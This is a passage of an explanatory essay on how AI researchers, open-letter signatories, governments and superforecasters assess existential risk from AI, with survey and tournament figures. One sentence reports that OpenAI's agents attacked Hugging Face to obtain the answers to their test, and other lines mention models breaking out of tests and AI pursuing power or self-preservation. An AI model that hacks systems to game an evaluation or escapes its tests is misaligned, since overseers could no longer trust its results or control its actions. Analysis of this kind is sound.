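No leader from Meta signed, and the center's press release notes this without giving a reason. LeCun gave his own reasons on Twitter, writing that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet, and that it was premature to discuss making it safe before anyone had a design for even dog-level AI. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, named pandemics, climate change and asteroids as the real existential risks and expected AI to help solve them. The philosopher Lazar and the computer scientists Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Other critics suspected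 that the executives had signed out of self-interest.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The October 2025 statement is nearly as short, but its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its preamble lists their concerns, beginning with economic obsolescence and disempowerment, followed by lost freedoms and national security risks, and ending with "potential human extinction".

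*Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) reports more than 1,000 signatories at the release. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Hinton and five Nobel laureates, along with political opponents such as Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Mike Mullen, formerly the most senior officer in the American armed forces, also signed. The former British defence secretary Lord Browne has made his own case for a ban. Stuart Russell saw the text as a request for adequate safety measures on a technology that, according to its own developers, might well cause extinction, and denied that it was a ban in the usual sense.

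Max Tegmark, the institute's president, invited the heads of all the American frontier developers to sign, and none did. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the sentence on extinction two years earlier. Several of their companies were trying to build superintelligence, which explains the difference. An employee of one leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he had not feared for his career.

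Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the most developed reasons for rejecting the statement, as thezvi reports. He argued that a ban would have to be global, because otherwise somebody would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible. Enforcing the ban would take a world body with almost unchecked power, which Ball thought would be worse than the danger. He particularly disliked the safety condition, because he could not see how research would proceed if superintelligence was banned until scientists agreed it was safe. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, endorsed Ball's view and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

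Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Other defenders pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without a world government. Ball answered, correctly, that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. The statement leaves open the hard questions of who would decide that scientists agree and how they could test the safety of a superintelligence that nobody is allowed to build. But these are objections to a law that nobody had yet drafted. A person can consistently believe that no company should build superintelligence under present conditions and that the world body Ball described would be a disaster.

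Some later campaigns focused even less on extinction. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is about keeping humans in charge of AI. Its backers that March included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious groups.

### Employees ask for the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get the answers to their test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter's full text is in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The employees who signed it wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems",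 and society might need to buy time. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if they all slowed down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind and the danger remains. Promises are not enough, because each company would need to know that its rivals were keeping theirs. The most important tools would therefore be ways to check what other developers are training, much as inspectors check missile silos under an arms-control treaty.

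None of the signatories was asking for a slowdown that summer. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Some newspapers missed the distinction, and Information Age reported that researchers had "begged" the government to slow AI down.

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios, but neither he nor Hassabis was among the prominent names at the top of the list on the first day. thezvi noticed that Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only company conspicuously absent. Musk had been the most famous signatory of the pause letter.

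Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, also signed. He explained that he did not know whether it would ever be necessary to slow AI down, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so. This is consistent with his objections in 2025 to a prohibition without a plan, because the employees were asking for a plan and did not call for a prohibition.

Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter but criticised it clause by clause. He thought the public would take "address emerging risks" to refer to models that break out of tests, while many signatories had in mind machines that multiply until they crush humanity. He wanted the letter to call for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that many people would not have signed if the letter had included the word "stop".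 This is probably right, so the absence of extinction from the letter reveals little about what its signatories believe.

### What governments have signed

Governments have faced a similar trade-off between precise wording and the number of signatories. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and mentioned problems of control. They did not mention extinction, and mostly promised to study the risks together and keep meeting.

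Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, though his call does not bind any government.

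In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three US state laws on AI safety urged the leading AI laboratories to work together to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe. They described recent reports of AI agents hacking companies as "a warning shot to us all".

### What a signature can show

The total number of signatures is the least useful part of an open letter. The superintelligence statement had more than 1,000 signatures at its release and more than 15,000 by that evening, according to the Future of Life Institute. thezvi counted 32,214 soon afterwards, a Center for AI Safety newsletter reported more than 50,000, and the total has since passed 134,000. This growth doesn't show that experts became more worried, because anyone with an email address could sign. The Future of Life Institute filters out spam and duplicates and confirms some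 signatures through direct contact or a public declaration, but these checks establish only that the signatories are real. *Pacing the Frontier* has about a hundredth as many names but is much better evidence of what people inside the companies think.

Even there, the signatories selected themselves. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, compared the first evening's list with employee numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Many of the other 96 per cent across the three companies had probably not seen the letter in its first few hours, and some may have agreed with it but preferred not to attract attention. In *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of that day's list, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. The figures therefore set a minimum for how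 many employees supported the request, but finding out what the typical employee believes would take a survey with a known sample.

Seventy signatories left public comments, and their views differed widely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building machines smarter than humans under present conditions "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely, but that the risk of a catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making existential risks more likely. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation at once, partly to protect jobs and the environment. Of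 these six, only Edwards-Appell and Scholz gave a reason that clearly concerns extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Following one person through several texts is more informative. Bengio signed the first four, including the two that would have stopped some AI development, so his concern does not depend on a convenient wording. Amodei signed the 2023 sentence and the 2026 letter but not the call for a prohibition between them. That record is consistent with believing that the danger is real and that his company, Anthropic, should keep going until everyone can stop together, but also with finding the less demanding statements useful. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 sentence, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

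## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

People who sign an open letter select themselves, so their views may not be typical of AI researchers. To learn what researchers in general believe, someone has to draw up a list, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, and then persuade as many of them as possible to answer.

Müller and Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They sent a short questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. They expected superintelligence to arrive within 30 years of machines reaching roughly human level, and put the chance that this would turn out bad or extremely bad for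 humanity at about one in three. Most replies came from the conference participants, who were already interested in the subject, so the result is a poor guide to what the rest of the profession thought.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, ran much larger surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, led by the researcher Katja Grace. In October 2025 Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon". The fullest published results are from the survey of October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4.

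For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had working email addresses for 18,459 of these people and offered each of them $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Of these, 2,778 (15 per cent) answered at least one question, which was enough to count as a response. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people (17 per cent) responded. The 2016 survey went to authors at the same two conferences, and 352 (21 per cent) responded.

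Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in two places. First, they asked all respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023.

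Later in the survey, each respondent got one of several questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2016 survey had no such question. The 2022 survey had two versions, with median answers of 5 and 10 per cent, and Grace and colleagues added a third in 2023. The table combines the 2023 figures from the journal article with the means in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

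| Outcome, as put to respondents in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

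### What a median of 5 per cent means

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. The main extinction question in 2023 had a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Five researchers answering 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 per cent would produce the same two figures. In that example, the mean is more than three times the median, mostly because of the one answer of 65 per cent. If that answer were 95 per cent instead, the mean would rise to 22.2 per cent and the median would stay the same.

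The median of 5 per cent means that at least half of the respondents considered a catastrophe at least 5 per cent likely. People sometimes misreport this as "5 per cent of AI researchers expect human extinction", but the figure is a probability, not a share of researchers. Someone who answers 5 per cent thinks the catastrophe will probably not happen. In the invented group, one researcher in five expects a catastrophe, and the median would still be 5 per cent if none of them did.

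It is also wrong to call the outcome just "extinction", because the question covers permanent disempowerment too. Grace accepts that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two, and thinks the share for literal extinction may be low, partly because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in written comments. The number is closer to an estimate of existential risk than of the chance that everyone dies.

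The answers are also rough. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet respondents asked the narrower question gave higher probabilities, perhaps because a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The first row of the table has a similar problem. "Extremely bad" outcomes include extinction, and the question assumes that very capable AI will exist, so the answers should be at least as high as those in the second row. But the mean was 9 per cent in the first row, where people divided 100 points among five outcomes, and 16.2 per cent in the second, where they gave a single number.

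Their forecasts of dates were even less consistent. Taken together, they gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap of about 70 years. With errors this large, the difference between a median of 5 per cent and one of 10 per cent means very little.

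In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 per cent or more. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, compared with 49 per cent in 2016. However, Grace and colleagues defined this research broadly. Their examples included work on making AI systems easier to interpret, which a person might support for reasons unrelated to extinction.

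Grace and colleagues also asked about parts of the argument for existential risk. They showed some respondents a summary by Stuart Russell, who warns that with a highly capable system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-four per cent called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field, but only 31 per cent thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Of 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Fifty-five per cent believed that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

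### The people who did not answer

Grace regards 15 per cent as a normal response rate for a survey of this size, but the results will still misrepresent the researchers contacted if those who answered hold different opinions from those who didn't. This is called non-response bias. For example, researchers who worry about AI might have been more likely to respond than those who find the worry silly.

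In 2023, 57.8 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent. If researchers who held that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, slightly less than half of all researchers held it, so even this modest bias would put the true median below 5 per cent. If they were three times as likely to respond, which would be a very large bias, about 31 per cent held it, still far too many to call the concern a fringe view.

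Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the bias was small. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15 per cent of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so very few can have quit in protest. This last argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73 per cent of respondents finished.

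Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Women, people working in industry and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to have responded. Most of these characteristics had little connection with people's forecasts, and seniority made little difference to how likely they thought extremely bad outcomes were. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to have responded, and researchers who had studied there gave a median probability of 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5 per cent for those who had studied in Europe or North America. The lower response rate in Asia therefore probably made the overall result too low.

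The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. Grace and colleagues asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (it had come up a few times in conversation), the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents. Among those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal", it was 9 per cent. People who have barely considered a question are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote an answer to it, so committed campaigners did not produce the 5 per cent median. Only about a tenth of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought.

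This deals well with the suspicion that too many worried people responded, but less well with the possibility that too few sceptics did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes one sceptic who declined to take part, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He was among the roughly 20,000 people on the 2023 mailing list, but after reading the questions he thought many of them were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer". Grace knows of a few other such refusals. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts let people who declined give their reasons, and 2 of the 12 who gave one objected to the effects they expected such research to have. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this objection is.

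Grace's evidence also suggests that many respondents were giving a first impression. An estimate from someone who cannot remember thinking about a subject is hardly an expert judgement, even if that person is an excellent AI researcher. It is still useful to know that their first impression was not zero, but they had not all studied the argument and arrived at 5 per cent.

### Affiliations, funding and guesswork

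Some critics object to the organisers rather than the sample. AI Impacts has connections to the AI safety community, and recipients who recognised its name could guess what the survey was about. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with no logo and others with different logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Before any reminders, each version had a response rate of 8 or 9 per cent. Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

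The money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both pay for work on existential risk. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. She argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing a bias and then introduce it on purpose. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of dishonesty, though funders and organisers can still influence which questions get asked. Anyone can check for that influence here, because Grace and colleagues published the questions and the anonymised data, and registered their analysis plan for 2023 in advance.

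The more serious complaint is about the choice of questions. Dietterich thought that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. Grace points out that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for predictions at all. They argue that Grace and colleagues treated AI researchers as if they had special access to the future, and that asking for a single probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

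Nobody has a tested model for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and Grace does not claim to have one. She gives two reasons for collecting guesses anyway. First, they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Second, governments have to guess, because any decision to hurry or regulate a technology already depends on some view of its dangers. The first reason is sound even if the guesses are inaccurate. The second supports using the numbers only if AI researchers guess better than other people, which is doubtful because specialists often forecast badly even in their own subject, and panels of practised forecasters have given much lower probabilities.

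Surveys by other organisers suggest that the AI Impacts results are not peculiar to one group, though the numbers vary. Grace and colleagues summarise several. In 2019, 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML estimated the probabilities of the same five outcomes, with a median of 2 per cent for "extremely bad". In 2022, 36 per cent of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree with this statement and still think such a catastrophe very unlikely, and humanity might recover from one.

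All these answers are old for such a fast-moving field. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes did not change, but it may have changed since.

### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) let researchers describe their worries in their own words. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a large online repository to take part. This group is wider than the one AI Impacts surveys, and includes social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool. The team first published its results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), with money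 from the public funder UK Research and Innovation.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The most common concern was malicious use (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). Only 3.4 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology, and that the public debate gives extreme dangers too much prominence.

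This is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, because the two teams measured different things. A researcher who puts the chance of permanent disempowerment at 5 per cent may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. That researcher's estimate would count towards the AI Impacts median, but the researcher would not be among the 3.4 per cent. The two surveys agree where they overlap. Misinformation also came first when Grace and colleagues asked people to rate 11 possible dangers, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

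The 3.4 per cent also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues divided the categories. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4 per cent) and for disempowerment (1 per cent). One respondent in the alignment category worried about "increasingly high-stakes decisions" by AI that might not share people's interests, which is close to the slow version of losing control. Together, the three categories make up at most 8.4 per cent. This is still a small minority, and it supports the more modest claim that existential risk is not what most AI researchers worry about first.

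Respondents' main worries varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Fifty-one per cent agreed that it was, and 24 per cent disagreed. About 5 per cent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Those who did not think it inevitable were five times as likely to name hype. Some of the disagreement about the danger is therefore about whether AGI will ever exist.

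This survey has a worse problem with non-response than the one it criticises. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts every survey that somebody started. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of the people they invited. They offered no payment and reported no comparison with people who did not reply, as Grace pointed out. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

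The researchers were much more positive about AI overall than the public. Only 9 per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of people in a British government survey. This also fits the AI Impacts results, in which many people who expected AI to turn out well still saw some chance of disaster.

### Does knowing the arguments make researchers more worried?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 replied. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several ideas from machine learning and AI safety.

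The answers fell roughly into two groups. Some respondents saw future AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. Others saw it as an agent that might be uncontrollable and would develop a drive to preserve itself. But the groups overlapped. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they thought the danger was real but smaller than is generally claimed.

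Many of these experts did not know the main argument for existential risk, at least by name. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, or had heard only the term. Only 2 per cent were as unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. This matters for the statement about switching AI off. The usual reply is that a capable system would have a reason to prevent it, and a researcher's response to the statement is not evidence that they rejected this reply if they had never met it.

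Still, the sample is too small and uneven to show that learning the arguments makes people worry. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety to which Field also belonged. People apply for such fellowships because they are already concerned. The AI Impacts surveys found a similar pattern in a much larger sample, where people who had thought more about the subject gave a higher median estimate. Grace and colleagues also warn that the concern may have come first.

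But Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning methods than the rest, so sceptics can reply that the people who worry most know less about how AI systems work.

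## How do forecasters and the public compare with AI researchers?

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost next year. Most of them know less about AI than AI researchers do, but they have had years of practice at estimating probabilities and checking their estimates against what happened. The median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, while the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at well under 1 per cent.

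### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament that produced this figure. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change.

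The institute's research director explained the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the institute merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes.

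Rewarding accuracy was harder. For questions with an answer by 2024 or 2030, the institute set money aside for bonuses and used a "proper scoring rule", under which people can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. One simple rule counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and that number. Someone who believes an event is 30 per cent likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they forecast 30 per cent and 0.25 if they forecast 10 per cent.

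A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate anyone, so for distant dates participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned money if they were right. Karger's team had tried this method, called reciprocal scoring, on 1,500 members of the public with short-range questions. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid to predict the truth, and both did better than people with no such incentive. But the institute mostly reports the medians of participants' own forecasts, and participants were not paid for the accuracy of those forecasts on the distant dates.

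Hadshar gives the medians for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes human extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

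These figures for AI are easy to confuse with the totals for all causes. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median expert, across all fields, put it at 6 per cent.

The tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 people as extinction, but not a future in which billions of people live on under the permanent control of AI. The AI Impacts question covered both outcomes. Because the tournament's AI experts were estimating a narrower outcome, their 3 per cent does not show that they were more optimistic than the researchers who answered 5 per cent.

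Superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone, though they considered a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity about twice as likely as an AI one (4 per cent against 2.13). They agreed with the experts on extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which both groups put at about 0.004 per cent. Astronomers have evidence of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable record for AI, on which the two groups disagreed.

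The AI experts in the tournament were also an unusual group. The institute invited people through laboratories, think tanks and professional contacts, and chose from about 500 applicants. About 42 per cent of all the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major risk. Karger thought the most worried experts might have been too busy working on the risks to take part. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong and preferred to spend their time on other things, such as crosswords.

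### Why months of argument moved few people

At the start, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5 per cent. By the end, these estimates had fallen to 3 and 0.38 per cent. The gap in percentage points roughly halved because the experts lowered their estimate, while the superforecasters moved slightly further away from the experts. The experts' final estimate was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

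Even this modest change may not have come from persuasion. Karger suggested that news during the tournament might have reassured the experts. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and this could have changed the median even if nobody changed their mind.

Some of the debate was poor. Karger recalled an expert relying on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster answering that these were just one philosopher's opinion. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement complained about the format. One remembered spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh in their mind. That participant had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous. Another had wanted to set up calls to find out where people really disagreed.

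Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the less flattering explanation that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions where events could not prove them wrong within their lifetimes. If people had weighed new evidence carefully, their views should have moved closer together. In support, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks the danger begins when AI far surpasses people should expect little of it in the next two years and much more of it after that.

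The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people and a better format. It chose domain experts who were worried about AI and a group of sceptics, mostly superforecasters. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger was satisfied that they understood each other's arguments by the end. The institute nevertheless reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

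Participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. The best one would be expected to narrow the initial gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one. Both sides therefore expected to hold much the same views after seeing the evidence, which makes their disagreement hard to settle.

The two groups did agree on some surprising things. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95 per cent of economically important kinds of mental work. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, that within the next 1,000 years AI would cause extinction or another disaster on a similar scale, such as the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. So the sceptics mainly doubted that a disaster would come this century. Forecasts for the next 1,000 years deserve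 even less trust than forecasts for 2100, but the sceptics did accept that AI could be dangerous.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts against them. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so.

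Four of the questions were about AI's performance on demanding tests, including tests of school and university subjects, comprehension of long texts, and competition mathematics. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results AI achieved, compared with 24.6 per cent from the experts. The largest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

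The experts' lead on AI did not extend to the other subjects, and over all the questions they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where the experts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be correct for AI.

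Participants who had made accurate short-range forecasts gave much the same range of answers about existential risk as those who had not. This does not support the conclusion that the people who were more wrong about AI's abilities were also more wrong about its dangers. One earlier result had favoured the lower estimates, because the people who were best at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well someone predicts other participants' forecasts, tended to see less risk. The top fifth of AI experts on that measure had a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100. But that group had only five people, and superforecasters may have scored well because they knew what other superforecasters thought.

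The results do weaken one reason for preferring the superforecasters. People trust them because their short-term forecasts have been accurate, but on AI they were less accurate than the experts. They had also given only a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, while the experts gave 9 per cent.

Faster AI progress should presumably raise superforecasters' estimate of the risk, but it is unclear by how much. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070. They had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225 per cent, so Hadshar concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled their estimate. However, the later question was not limited to extinction caused by AI. Superforecasters had already given extinction from all causes a median of 1 per cent, so part of the increase may come from the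 wording.

### The expert panel of 2026

Newer forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel address the speed of progress directly. The panel's AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions in a series of surveys, or waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

The institute asked panel members to estimate the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered for a future with slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and one with rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

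| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A reader can combine the two rows by deciding how likely each future is. If the reader gives rapid progress a 30 per cent chance and slow progress 70 per cent, the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 per cent. With the weights reversed, it is 7.6 per cent.

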